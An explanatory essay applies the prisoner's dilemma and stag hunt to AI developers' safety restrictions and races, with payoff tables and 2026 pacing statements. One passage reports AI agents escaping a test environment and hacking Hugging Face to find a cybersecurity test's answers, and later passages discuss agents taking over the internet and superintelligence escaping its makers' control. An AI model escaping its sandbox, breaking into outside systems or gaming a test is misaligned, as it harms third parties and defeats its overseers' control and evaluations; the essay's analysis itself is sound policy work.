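# The prisoner's dilemma in technology safety: why developers break shared restrictions and how cooperation might be restored

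## What a prisoner's dilemma is and how safety restrictions can become one

In a prisoner's dilemma, each participant does better by breaking an arrangement, whatever the others do, but all would be better off if everyone kept it than if everyone broke it. Game theorists have studied the problem since about 1950, and scholars in other fields have applied it to military spending, price setting, pollution and shared pastures. It can also arise in technology safety. The developers of a risky technology may all prefer everyone testing before release to nobody testing, yet each may still gain by skipping the tests. People who study AI disagree about whether its developers are in this position. One of the plainest illustrations of the dilemma comes from ice hockey.

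*Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, by the economist Thomas Schelling (1973), begins with a Newsweek report on why hockey players went without helmets even after a stick had injured the brain of Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins. Some were vain, some feared ridicule, and many believed that a helmet would make them play worse. One player called it foolish not to wear a helmet but said he went without "because the other guys don't", and that "nobody would mind" if the league required them. Green's teammate Don Awrey said he would wear one from then on, whatever anyone said, but Schelling noted that Boston television viewers knew he did not. According to a Taipei Times column (2005) on Schelling's later work, players almost always favour a helmet rule in secret votes.

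A hockey player who leaves his helmet off can vote for a rule requiring helmets without contradicting himself. When he chooses only for himself, wearing a helmet puts him at a disadvantage against bareheaded opponents. The rule removes that disadvantage by making every player wear one.

### Two developers

Suppose two companies, A and B, have agreed to test every new AI model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. Each can keep this restriction (cooperate) or break it (defect). A's payoff comes first in each cell of the table.

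| | B keeps the restriction | B breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the restriction** | R, R | S, T |
| **A breaks it** | T, S | P, P |

R is the reward each company gets when both perform the tests. T is the temptation, the payoff to a company that skips them while its rival performs them. P is the punishment each gets when both skip them, and S is the sucker's payoff, which goes to a company that tests alone. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S.

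If B keeps the restriction, A gets R by keeping it and T by breaking it, and T is larger. If B breaks it, A gets S by keeping it and P by breaking it, and P is larger. Breaking the restriction is therefore A's dominant strategy, meaning that it gives A a better result whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both companies end up with P when they could have had R. Neither can improve its result alone, because the first to return to testing would drop from P to S.

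The name comes from a story about two arrested men in separate cells, each of whom can go free by confessing while the other stays silent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, last revised in 2025), the mathematician Albert Tucker invented the story to explain a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had devised at the RAND Corporation. In 1950, Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play the game a hundred times in a row. The theory of the time suggested that the colleagues should settle into constant defection, but they did not.

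A promise to keep a safety restriction does not change the argument unless breaking the promise carries some penalty. A and B could sincerely agree that testing is wise and still face the same four payoffs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that unselfish players can fall into the same trap, because a payoff stands for whatever the player cares about. A company that valued public safety above profit could still rank the outcomes T, R, P, S if it believed that the public was safer with its own model in the lead than with a rival's.

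### Many developers

Most technologies have more than two developers, and some may keep a restriction while others break it. In a simple model of these mixed cases, there are n developers, and each one that keeps the restriction loses an amount c through delay, staff time or lost sales. Its restraint creates a benefit b, such as a lower chance of an accident that would discredit the whole industry. All n developers share that benefit equally, including those that break the restriction.

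A developer therefore gets back only b/n from its own restraint. The trap exists when c is between b/n and b, because a developer then loses by keeping the restriction, even though the group as a whole gains each time a member keeps it. With five developers, a benefit of 10 and a cost of 3, each act of restraint returns 2 to every developer, and the payoffs are as follows.

| Number of other developers keeping the restriction | Payoff from keeping it | Payoff from breaking it |
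|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 4 | 7 | 8 |

If all five developers keep the restriction, each gets 7. If only one breaks it, that developer gets 8. If all five break it, each gets 0, and if only one keeps it, that developer gets −1. Whatever the others do, a developer gets exactly 1 more by breaking the restriction, because keeping it means giving up 3 and getting 2 back. When one developer breaks a restriction that everyone else keeps, it gains 1 and the other four lose 2 each.

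The lone defector, with its payoff of 8, is free riding because it benefits from safety that the other developers provide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* includes cases where people contribute through restraint, such as limiting pollution, as well as the more familiar cases where they contribute money. A shared safety restriction depends on restraint in the same way. The incentive that tempted the lone defector can also lead all five developers to skip their tests. Each then gets 0, and none is free riding because no one is still taking precautions that the others could exploit.

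The best-known picture of that end state is Garrett Hardin's. In a 1968 article in *Science* he described herdsmen on an open pasture, each of whom keeps the whole income from an extra cow and bears only a fraction of the damage it does to the grass. Each keeps adding cows until the pasture fails. "Freedom in a commons brings ruin to all," he wrote. What Hardin added to the theory was mainly this image of a resource destroyed by people acting sensibly, along with a remedy, coercion. (The article was largely a plea for coercive limits on having children, a part that those who borrow the pasture seldom repeat.)

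Three years earlier, the economist Mancur Olson had published *The Logic of Collective Action*, the first book-length study of free riding. Olson explained why the problem grows with the size of the group, as the example above illustrates. With three developers instead of five, each would recover 3.33 of the benefit from its own restraint, more than the cost of 3, so none would gain by defecting. With ten, each would recover only 1, and the gain from defecting would be 2, compared with 1 for five developers, even though universal restraint would still be worth 7 to each. Olson proposed solving the problem by attaching a private benefit to taking part, as a trade union does when it offers its members cheaper insurance. In the five-developer case, restraint would be the better choice if each developer that kept the restriction received a private benefit worth more than 1.

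Restraint can benefit those who practise it even when others do not. Schelling asked how small a group could gain by holding back while everyone else carried on. In the example, two developers are enough. Each gets 1 instead of 0, while the three free riders get 4 apiece. The pair may resent the free riders, but it is still better off than if nobody had tested. Schelling also saw that a group of cooperators can grow too large for its own good. Once four developers have committed themselves unconditionally, the fifth gets 8 by staying out and 7 by joining, so it has no reason to join. The four could persuade it to join only by threatening to give up their own restraint, so their commitment would have to be conditional from the start.

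All of this rests on the strong assumption that each developer's caution adds its share of safety no matter what the rest do. Schelling contrasted a lighthouse, which a few shipowners can profitably finance however many others use the light, with a ration on whaling, which is worthless to those who obey it if enough other ships hunt without limit. Some safety measures resemble the lighthouse. For example, test methods published by one developer are useful to all. Other measures resemble the whaling ration or are even more fragile. If one careless release can cause the whole disaster, the caution of four other developers may reduce the risk very little.

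The philosopher Philip Pettit described a harsher possibility, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses as foul dealing. A free rider benefits without contributing, while a foul dealer leaves the cooperators worse off than if nobody had cooperated. Pettit's example is disarmament, where the one party that keeps its weapons can subjugate the rest. In the five-developer example, a lone defector is only a free rider, since the four developers who keep the restriction still get 5 each. In a contest where a lead brings lasting power over rivals, a defector could be a foul dealer, and fear of the sucker's payoff would then outweigh the temptation to gain. How such a race unfolds depends on the tradeoff between speed and risk, which this model is too simple to capture.

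### When the game repeats

Developers face this choice again with each model they release. A company that skips its tests this year may find next year that the others have stopped testing too. That prospect can make restraint worthwhile even for a developer that cares only about its own payoff.

Let δ be the weight, between 0 and 1, that a developer gives to the next round compared with the present one. It is low for a developer that needs results now, and low also for one that expects the contest to be over soon. Suppose a defection goes unnoticed for k rounds, after which cooperation ends for good. A developer that keeps the restriction gets R in every round. One that breaks it gets T for k rounds and P in every round after that. Adding up the weighted payoffs and multiplying both totals by 1 − δ, restraint is at least as good when

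R ≥ (1 − δ^k)T + δ^k P,

which rearranges to

δ^k ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

The right-hand side compares what a developer gains by cheating with what it loses when the cheating ends. In the five-developer example it is (8 − 7)/(8 − 0), or 1/8. For a fairly impatient developer with δ = 0.5, permanent restraint is worth 7 + 3.5 + 1.75 and so on, which totals 14. A defection that stays hidden for three rounds brings 8 + 4 + 2, also 14, so cooperation is just sustainable. A fourth hidden round raises the total to 15, and cheating becomes the better choice. A more patient developer with δ = 0.9 would keep the restriction even if detection took 19 rounds.

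Quick detection can therefore make up for impatience. This is the basic argument for verification, which means any way for others to check that a developer is keeping the restriction. Cooperation is also harder to sustain with more developers. With ten developers and the same costs and benefits, the right-hand side rises from 1/8 to 2/9, so the developer with δ = 0.5 would cheat if it could hide for three rounds.

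The same arithmetic appears in economists' work on price fixing. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, works out when competing firms can keep prices high without a formal agreement. In the simplest case, where rivals respond one round after a price cut, two firms need a δ of at least 1/2, three need at least 2/3, and n firms need at least 1 − 1/n. These firms restrain themselves at their customers' expense, whereas a safety restriction is supposed to protect the public, but the incentives to cooperate or cheat have the same form.

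The report also gives reasons not to expect too much from repetition. Easy entry weakens the threat of retaliation, because a firm has less to lose if newcomers are going to take the profits anyway. Collusion is also harder in innovative markets, and AI is among the most innovative. Finally, retaliation deters a firm only if it expects the others to carry it out, and the five developers might not. If one defects and the other four respond by abandoning their own tests, the four get 0 each, but if they continue without the defector they get 5 each. A developer that expects them to continue can defect and collect 8 indefinitely. Punishments aimed only at the defector, such as shutting it out of something the others share, would be more credible.

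Cooperation can also break down when players know which round is last. In that round there is no future cooperation to protect, so everyone defects. Nothing done in the second-to-last round can change that, so everyone defects there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that real players in long games mostly do not defect until the last few rounds. But a developer convinced that one particular model will decide everything is in effect playing its last round, and under the formula it has no reason for restraint.

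*The Evolution of Cooperation*, by the political scientist Robert Axelrod (1984), made the repeated prisoner's dilemma famous. Axelrod invited game theorists to submit computer programs, which played the game against one another hundreds of times. Tit for Tat, one of the simplest programs, won. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move. It won again in a second tournament of 63 entries, whose designers all knew the results of the first. Axelrod attributed its success to its being "nice" (it never defects first), quick to retaliate, quick to forgive, and easy for opponents to understand. *Citation Classic Commentary* (Axelrod, 1992) restates his broader conclusion that cooperation can emerge among egoists without a central authority if "the shadow of the future is long enough".

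Axelrod's conclusion has held up better than Tit for Tat, the strategy that won his tournament. When researchers closely repeated the tournament two decades later, Tit for Tat came fourteenth out of fifty. A strategy's success depends heavily on which others it meets. Mathematically, steady cooperation is stable in a repeated game if players care enough about the future, but so are permanent defection and many patterns in between. Repetition therefore makes restraint possible, but the players still need a way to reach it.

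### When trust is enough

Some situations that look like a prisoner's dilemma are stag hunts, in which the reward for mutual cooperation (R) is greater than the temptation to defect (T). The name comes from a passage in Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag only if both take part, and either can leave to catch a hare alone. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, each hunter gets 4 if they hunt the stag together, a hunter who goes for hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and one left waiting for the stag gets 0. Each hunter does best by cooperating if the other cooperates and defecting if the other defects, so the outcome depends on trust. The stag hunt is also called a trust dilemma or an assurance game.

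Hunters may still not trust each other enough to cooperate. A hunter does better to stay with the stag only if the chance that his partner will stay too is at least 75 per cent. In larger groups, hunters need more confidence in each member. If the stag required five hunters and each of the other four were 90 per cent reliable, the chance of all four turning up would be about 66 per cent, so a hunter would do better to go after hare.

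A small change turns the five developers' dilemma into a stag hunt. Suppose customers avoid a company that skips tests when all its rivals perform them, which lowers its payoff by 2. That company now gets 6, less than the 7 it would get by testing. But if nobody tests, customers have no careful rival to turn to, and a company that starts testing alone still gets −1 instead of 0. Either situation, with all five companies testing or none of them testing, can now last.

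The hockey player who went bareheaded because the others did could have been in either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, depending on whether he would wear a helmet if everyone else already did. If he thought helmets slowed him down, he would take his off to gain an advantage, which is a prisoner's dilemma, but if he feared only ridicule he would keep it on, which is a stag hunt. Much of the disagreement over AI is about whether its developers would keep to a safety restriction if everyone else did.

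Different remedies work for a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma. Schelling distinguished situations where people will keep to the better outcome once everyone expects it, for which he thought communication might be enough, from those that need coercion, an enforceable contract, or some way of making each person's choice depend on everyone else's. Going first can also help in a stag hunt, because a second hunter who sees the first set out after the stag does better by following. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, going first achieves nothing. David Hume described two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Once the farmer with the earlier harvest has been helped, he has no reason to return the favour. The other foresees this and doesn't help him, so both lose their crops.

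Besides imposing penalties, a rule can protect the reputation of people who take precautions. Schelling observed that spectators may think a player cowardly for choosing to wear a helmet, but nobody thinks a baseball player timid for wearing the batting helmet his league requires. A testing requirement might likewise keep a careful company from looking slow to its investors.

### Restraint without an outside ruler

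Hardin's herdsmen might preserve the pasture by making and enforcing their own rules, without dividing it into private plots or having the state police it. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had sustained shared natural resources this way.

Ostrom's 2009 Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, brought together her later evidence from experiments and fieldwork. In laboratory versions of the problem, anonymous people who cannot communicate take too much from a common pool. Letting them talk reduces the overuse and raises their joint earnings, even though their promises are not binding and standard theory predicts no effect. Large studies of irrigation in Nepal and of forests around the world also challenge the assumption that governments always manage such resources better than the people who use them. These findings count against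 the bleakest reading of the prisoner's dilemma, in which unenforced promises have no effect, but they are weaker evidence about companies with billions at stake than about villagers or experimental volunteers.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists six conditions from Ostrom's later work under which self-government works. Members have reliable information about the advantages and disadvantages of different actions. They see the resource as important to their own goals, they care about being known as people who return cooperation, and they can communicate. Informal monitoring and punishment are feasible and seem legitimate to them. They also have leadership and trust built by solving earlier problems together. Small groups with a common culture meet these conditions more easily than large ones. Ostrom thought global agreements could succeed, but only with support from national, regional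 and local efforts in which the same conditions were strongly present.

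## The view that no developer can slow down alone

Many people who build advanced AI see their companies as being in the position of Hardin's herdsmen. They would like the whole industry to move more carefully, but they expect that a company that slowed down alone would only lose its place to a less careful rival. By the end of July 2026, executives at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had signed a statement to that effect. Three researchers at OpenAI had worked out much of the reasoning in 2019.

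### Why companies normally pay for safety

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) begins with the ordinary reasons companies make their products safe. Customers who can tell a safe product from a dangerous one will pay more for the safe one. A company that injures people loses its reputation and may lose lawsuits, and regulators can fine it. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, yet these pressures keep them from competing by skipping safety work.

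Askell and colleagues thought all of these pressures were weaker for AI. Customers cannot judge the safety of a complex model, and even its developers struggle to predict how it will fail. The harm often falls on people other than the customer, as when a court buys a biased program for assessing defendants before trial. Lawsuits deter less when the possible damage exceeds everything the company owns, because the company cannot pay for the rest. Regulators need a detailed understanding of the technology, and a company that dislikes one country's rules can often move to another.

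Racing weakens these pressures further. Suppose several companies are building similar systems, and each would rather finish first than second and second than third. If one cuts its testing to go faster, it improves its chances at the others' expense, so they cut their testing too. The companies end up in roughly the order they started in, but with more dangerous systems. Askell and colleagues noted that the public sometimes gains when companies are caught in this kind of trap. A price war, for example, hurts sellers but helps their customers, whereas a race to the bottom on safety can hurt both.

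### Five conditions that favour cooperation

When would a company do better by being careful? Let p be the probability, in company A's judgement, that company B will keep a shared restriction. With the payoffs from the two-company game described earlier, A expects more from keeping the restriction than from breaking it when

pR + (1 − p)S > pT + (1 − p)P.

Askell and colleagues identified five factors that make this more likely. The table illustrates them with invented numbers, starting from a prisoner's dilemma in which R = 3, T = 5, P = 1 and S = 0. Each change adds to the ones above it.

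| Factor | Example | Change | A cooperates if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | None of the factors applies | None | No value is high enough |
| Low advantage: cheating on a careful rival gains less | Large customers refuse an untested model when a tested one is available | T falls to 2.5 | 67% |
| Low exposure: being careful alone costs less | Companies share safety research, so a careful company loses less ground | S rises to 0.5 | 50% |
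| Shared downside: universal carelessness is worse for everyone | Companies expect an accident to bring harsh rules for the whole industry | P falls to 0.75 | 33% |
| Shared upside: universal care is better for everyone | Hospitals start buying AI once every supplier tests it | R rises to 3.5 | 20% |
| High trust: A is more confident in B | B lets outsiders visit and explains its release decisions | p rises | Still 20%, but A is more likely to reach it |

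In the starting game, A would break the restriction even if it were certain B would keep it. Trust matters only when T falls below R, which turns the game into a stag hunt. Askell and colleagues used the broader term "collective action problem", which covers both games.

They also expected cooperation to be harder in a close race, because a small cut in testing could then decide who leads. OpenAI had addressed this danger in 2018 by promising to stop competing with a safety-conscious project, and to help it instead, if that project came close to building artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) before OpenAI did.

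### How the view spread in 2026

Researchers were warning of a possible race to the bottom in 2019, and by 2026 AI companies were saying they were in one. On 4 June 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Marina Favaro and the company's co-founder Jack Clark. Favaro and Clark reported that Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code added to Anthropic's codebase. They warned that AI might eventually design its own successors without human help, a process called recursive self-improvement.

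Favaro and Clark thought the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause the development of the most capable models. They expected Anthropic to use that option if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. They wrote that one company could pause immediately, but that this would accomplish much less because it would mainly change which company was in front. They also recognized that a joint pause would be fragile, because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos and a company that secretly carried on could take the lead. Anthropic's condition fits a prisoner's dilemma, since verification would reduce the temptation to cheat in secret.

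OpenAI had given a different answer to the same problem a day or two earlier, in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). It also expected recursive self-improvement to increase competitive pressure on developers and nations. But while Anthropic offered its rivals a conditional commitment, OpenAI argued that no single company should decide the pace of AI and that democratic governments should set the rules.

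Many of the two companies' employees soon signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement published on 28 July with the names of 1,171 employees of leading AI companies. The count soon passed 1,200. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. The signatories wrote that every company and country was "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing, the deliberate slowing of AI progress.

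The signers were not yet asking anyone to slow down. According to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, said they did not want a pause. Some used stronger language in their personal comments, including Leo Gao of OpenAI, who described a "deadly race" in which "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed partly so that everyone would know that others also saw a possible need for coordination. He hoped companies would start designing ways to coordinate before the government became involved.

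A week before the statement, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* described the companies' position as "the classic prisoner's dilemma". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording of the employees' statement.

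On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the industry had to slow how fast it improved its models. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling more capable ones. Now, he believed, an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger. Anthropic would begin by admitting outside inspectors, whether or not others did. A limit on speed, however, would require coordination among companies in democratic countries, and eventually with authoritarian governments. Amodei argued that coordinated pacing would allow time for this research without depriving developers of their commercial advantage or the United States of its lead.

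Altman and Elon Musk, the owner of the rival developer xAI, agreed within hours. Altman wrote that OpenAI had been discussing the need for pacing for weeks and would also admit independent evaluators (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, had already publicly supported having the ability to slow down, according to a comment that the Google researcher Stephanie Chan attached to the July statement.

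### The argument in four premises

The people who hold this view put it in different ways, but their argument comes down to four premises:

1. Safety work costs speed.
2. Speed decides who leads.
3. The harm of an accident falls on everyone.
4. No promise to hold back is enforceable.

If all four are true, developers face the same dilemma as the five in the earlier example, and the main disadvantage of restraint is that they fall behind rivals.

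Safety work slows a company down because it uses staff and computing power that could go into the next model, and because the company may have to delay a release until it has finished testing. Under the pacing that Amodei proposed, companies could keep training models but would have to take enough time to make each one safe and let outsiders confirm that they had done so.

The harm can fall on others, as it did when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that had no part in the test. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

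Promises are hard to enforce partly because developers cannot see what their rivals are training. Competition law is another obstacle. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) warned that US antitrust law might prevent companies from agreeing to the kind of pause Anthropic had proposed. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) had already argued that fear of antitrust scrutiny could discourage companies from even testing their models together.

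The argument depends most heavily on the premise that speed decides who leads. In the earlier example with five developers, each one lost 3 through its own restraint and gained only 2. Suppose that 2 of the 3 came from sales lost to faster rivals. If speed made no difference to sales, each developer would lose only 1 and still gain 2. It would then benefit from testing its models whatever the others did, and nobody would need an enforceable promise.

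This premise is also the easiest to doubt. Askell and colleagues acknowledged that being first might bring little advantage in AI. Companies that enter a market later can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and some business scholars think these later entrants often do better. Askell and colleagues meant their 2019 analysis for the more pessimistic case in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage.

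Those who think that case has arrived point to how quickly AI is now improving. According to Anthropic, the length of task that models can reliably complete used to double every seven months and now doubles about every four. A company three months behind its rival would have models that could handle tasks about 74 per cent as long at the old rate, but only about 60 per cent as long at the new one. If better models also speed up research, the leader could keep pulling away. Askell and colleagues warned that very rapid progress could also make the race more like a game played only once, with little chance to reward or punish a rival later.

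Speed could matter financially even if no technical lead lasts. *We Should Slow Down* (2026), a blog post by a supporter of the July statement, describes the two leading companies as driven by competition and by the need to pay off debts and justify their valuations. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public that summer, though OpenAI later said it would not do so in 2026 while it continued its safety efforts.

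### Whether companies use the trap as an excuse

A company that promises to slow down only if its rivals do may never have to slow down. The AI Daily Brief reported that critics of the July statement complained that the industry was asking Washington to stop work it could stop itself. Others suspected the companies of seeking rules that would protect them from competitors. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that Anthropic had reportedly filed to go public, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion, days before its June essay.

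O'Callahan (2026), in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, replied that the signers he knew were sincere. He suspected that people looked for hidden motives partly because it would be disturbing if AI developers really believed the situation was so serious. The prisoner's dilemma also gives the companies a defence, because a company can sincerely want a limit on everyone while refusing to adopt it alone, like the hockey players who wanted a helmet rule.

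That defence shows only that the companies could be sincere. A company with no intention of slowing down could make the same conditional promise, since the promise does not bind it until its rivals accept. The steps companies take without waiting for their rivals are better evidence. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that Anthropic had repeatedly given up revenue or substantial parts of its lead for its mission. However, the company has also dropped an earlier commitment to pause. Altman said that OpenAI paused its own model training after the Hugging Face incident. In September, he said that the company did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, as ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported.

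The trap could therefore explain why a developer refuses to give up its lead, but it doesn't excuse failing to take precautions that would barely slow it down, such as publishing its test methods. Askell and colleagues also warned that treating companies as driven purely by profit can be self-fulfilling. A developer that expects its rivals to skimp on safety has a reason to do the same.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted that a race to the bottom was under way but objected to letting the industry police itself, especially under a plan from the head of the company then winning the race. The four premises support that objection, because if competition is strong enough to make companies act against their own judgement on safety, it could also influence the rules they write for themselves.

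## The view that the race is a different game

A developer that breaks a safety restriction and finishes first may still suffer from what it has built, because an accident that harms everyone also harms the company that caused it. If the harm is great enough, breaking the restriction is no longer a dominant strategy. Companies or governments that feel forced to race could then do better, even selfishly, by holding back whenever their rivals do.

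The researcher Katja Grace illustrated this with invented games in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). In her ordinary arms race, a side loses 1 unit by building weapons, and a side with more weapons than its rival takes 10 units from it. Building is the better choice whatever the rival does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. In what she called the suicide race, both sides lose everything if either builds, so neither has a reason to. Grace then combined the two games. If either side builds, there is a 50 per cent chance that both lose 10 units, and if they survive, a lone builder takes 10 from its rival.

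A lone builder in the combined game is as likely to gain 10 as to lose 10, so on average it loses only the 1 it spent on building. A side that holds back while its rival builds loses 10 on average, and if both build, each loses 6. Each side does best by copying the other, which makes the game a stag hunt. Holding back is the better choice only if a side is at least 80 per cent sure that its rival will do the same. But Grace sets the loss from a catastrophe at 10, the same as from an ordinary defeat. If it were 100, a side would need to be only 8 per cent sure.

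*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, takes up an objection from Hunter Ash, a critic of AI safety arguments. Ash had written that restraint makes sense only if the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". A side that holds back, he argued, could not build its own superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost everything) in time to answer a rival's. The post's reply is a short calculation. Suppose a lone builder gains V if its AI stays under control and loses L if it does not, and the chance of losing control is q. On average it gets

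(1 − q)V − qL,

which is worse than the 0 it would get if nobody built when q is above V/(V + L). That is 50 per cent only if doom is exactly as bad as winning is good. If doom is nine times as bad, a 10 per cent risk is enough, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1 per cent is enough. The post notes that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10 per cent or more.

### One set of payoffs, three games

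In the post's model, a second builder adds no risk. But two sides in a hurry might both cut corners, so a fuller model should include a separate risk for that case. In this example, a lone builder gains V = 10 and the side left behind loses D = 10. Each side loses L = 100 in a catastrophe, which has probability q if one side builds and q′ if both do. For simplicity, the winner's gain counts even if a catastrophe follows.

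If both sides hold back, each gets 0. If only one side builds, it gets V − qL and its rival gets −D − qL. If both build, each has an even chance of winning and gets (V − D)/2 − q′L. The table shows one side's average payoffs at three levels of risk.

| | q = 5%, q′ = 10% | q = 20%, q′ = 25% | q = 20%, q′ = 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It builds, rival holds back | 5 | −10 | −10 |
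| It holds back, rival builds | −15 | −30 | −30 |
| Both build | −10 | −25 | −35 |
| Best choice if rival holds back | Build | Hold back | Hold back |
| Best choice if rival builds | Build | Build | Hold back |
| Game | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Holding back is dominant |

When the rival is holding back, building pays only if q is below V/L, which is 10 per cent here. When the rival is already building, some of the danger exists anyway, and what matters is how much a second builder adds. Joining the race replaces certain defeat with an even chance of winning, an improvement worth (V + D)/2, or 10. Building therefore pays if q′ − q is below 10 percentage points. (If q is 5 per cent and q′ is 20 per cent, each side does best by doing the opposite of the other. This is the game of chicken, in which both may build because each expects the other to give way.)

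Fear of defeat has a smaller effect than people often assume. In the stag hunt in the table, a side should hold back if it is at least one-third sure that its rival will. If being left behind were three times as bad, it would need to be at least 60 per cent sure. That makes cooperation harder, but a side that trusted its rival to hold back would still have no reason to cheat, because D, the harm of being left behind, does not affect the payoff from building alone.

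People who disagree about which game this is may therefore disagree only about the size of the risk. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys of more than 2,700 AI researchers in which 38 to 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a disaster such as a permanent loss of human control. With the table's invented payoffs, the game stops being a prisoner's dilemma when the risk reaches 10 per cent, so these researchers would disagree about which game the developers are playing.

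Two rivals can also be in different games at the same time. Suppose one side believes the risks are 5 and 10 per cent and builds whatever happens. That alone rules out mutual restraint. If the other side believes the risks are 20 and 25 per cent, it would have kept an agreement, but it now builds too because it prefers −25 to −30. If it believes they are 20 and 35 per cent, it holds back and lets the more optimistic side win.

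### When the prize is part of the danger

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, applied this kind of reasoning to the United States and China. They started from the assumptions of people who want the United States to race, namely that the first state to build a superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, understand this and put their own survival first. They argued that if these assumptions are true, racing is extremely dangerous.

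A superintelligence could give such an advantage over a nuclear power only by undermining that power's ability to retaliate. A government that saw a rival approaching that point might attack the rival's data centres before the project was finished, perhaps with cyberweapons or conventional missiles. The builder could hardly keep such a large project secret. An AI capable of defeating a superpower's armed forces could also destroy its own makers if they lost control of it. The advantage would have to come from a sudden leap in ability, since gradual progress would let other states keep up. Control would also be hardest during a sudden leap. Even if the makers kept control, the few people in charge of the system could dominate their own country, which would defeat the purpose of racing to protect democracy.

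In the table's terms, the assumptions that make V large also raise the chance of disaster. Katzke and Futerman concluded that the race is a trust dilemma, or stag hunt.

Their argument works best against people who expect a decisive advantage. If AI spreads gradually through the economy, as electricity did, the gains from winning and the danger may both be smaller. Their reasoning doesn't establish which game would result in that case. They also assumed that states want security more than dominance.

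### Why leaders might build anyway

Katzke and Futerman gave an example in which a rational government builds a superintelligence despite the danger. The United States believes that if it builds one, there is a 10 per cent chance it will lose control of it. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control of its own, whether or not China keeps control. It builds, because 10 per cent is less than 20. But in the example, the United States cannot influence China's choice. An agreement that brought the 20 per cent down to 5 would make holding back the better choice.

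Leaders may also value winning more than the table's payoffs reflect. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump as declaring "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" If a leader valued victory at 25 instead of 10, the stag hunt at risks of 20 and 25 per cent would become a prisoner's dilemma again, because building alone would be worth 5. A reader of the 2026 post suggested a more personal reason, that someone who expects superintelligence to cure ageing may see delay as a death sentence. The writer replied that few government officials think this way but heads of AI companies very well might.

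Other leaders may discount the catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues point out that American politicians face an election every four years, which can make short-term choices attractive even when they harm the country later. A leader who counted only 40 of the 100 units of loss would also be back in a prisoner's dilemma at those risks, because building alone would bring a gain of 2.

A developer could take the danger seriously and still think its own AI much safer than a rival's. If it put the risk from its own system at 5 per cent and the risk from a rival's at 20 per cent, it would want to build while its rival held back. Its rival might believe the reverse. Chief executives' public estimates of the overall risk are therefore weaker evidence of their incentives than the post suggests.

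The stag hunt argument is also weaker for smaller accidents, such as the Hugging Face break-in. A developer can expect to survive accidents of that size, and if outsiders suffer most of the harm, it will still be tempted to cut testing.

A lead can divide the two sides further. Roussel and colleagues modelled a leader and a laggard who can each race, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if the racer wins, or pause to make their AI safe. Suppose the leader has an 88 per cent chance of winning when both make the same choice. If the leader pauses, the laggard can raise its chance from 12 to 38 per cent by racing. If catastrophe is three times as bad as a safe victory is good, the leader pauses and the laggard races in their model, a situation they call "Subversion". They found that a joint pause is possible under a wider range of conditions when the winner's advantage is smaller, or when neither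 side is sure that superintelligence is possible.

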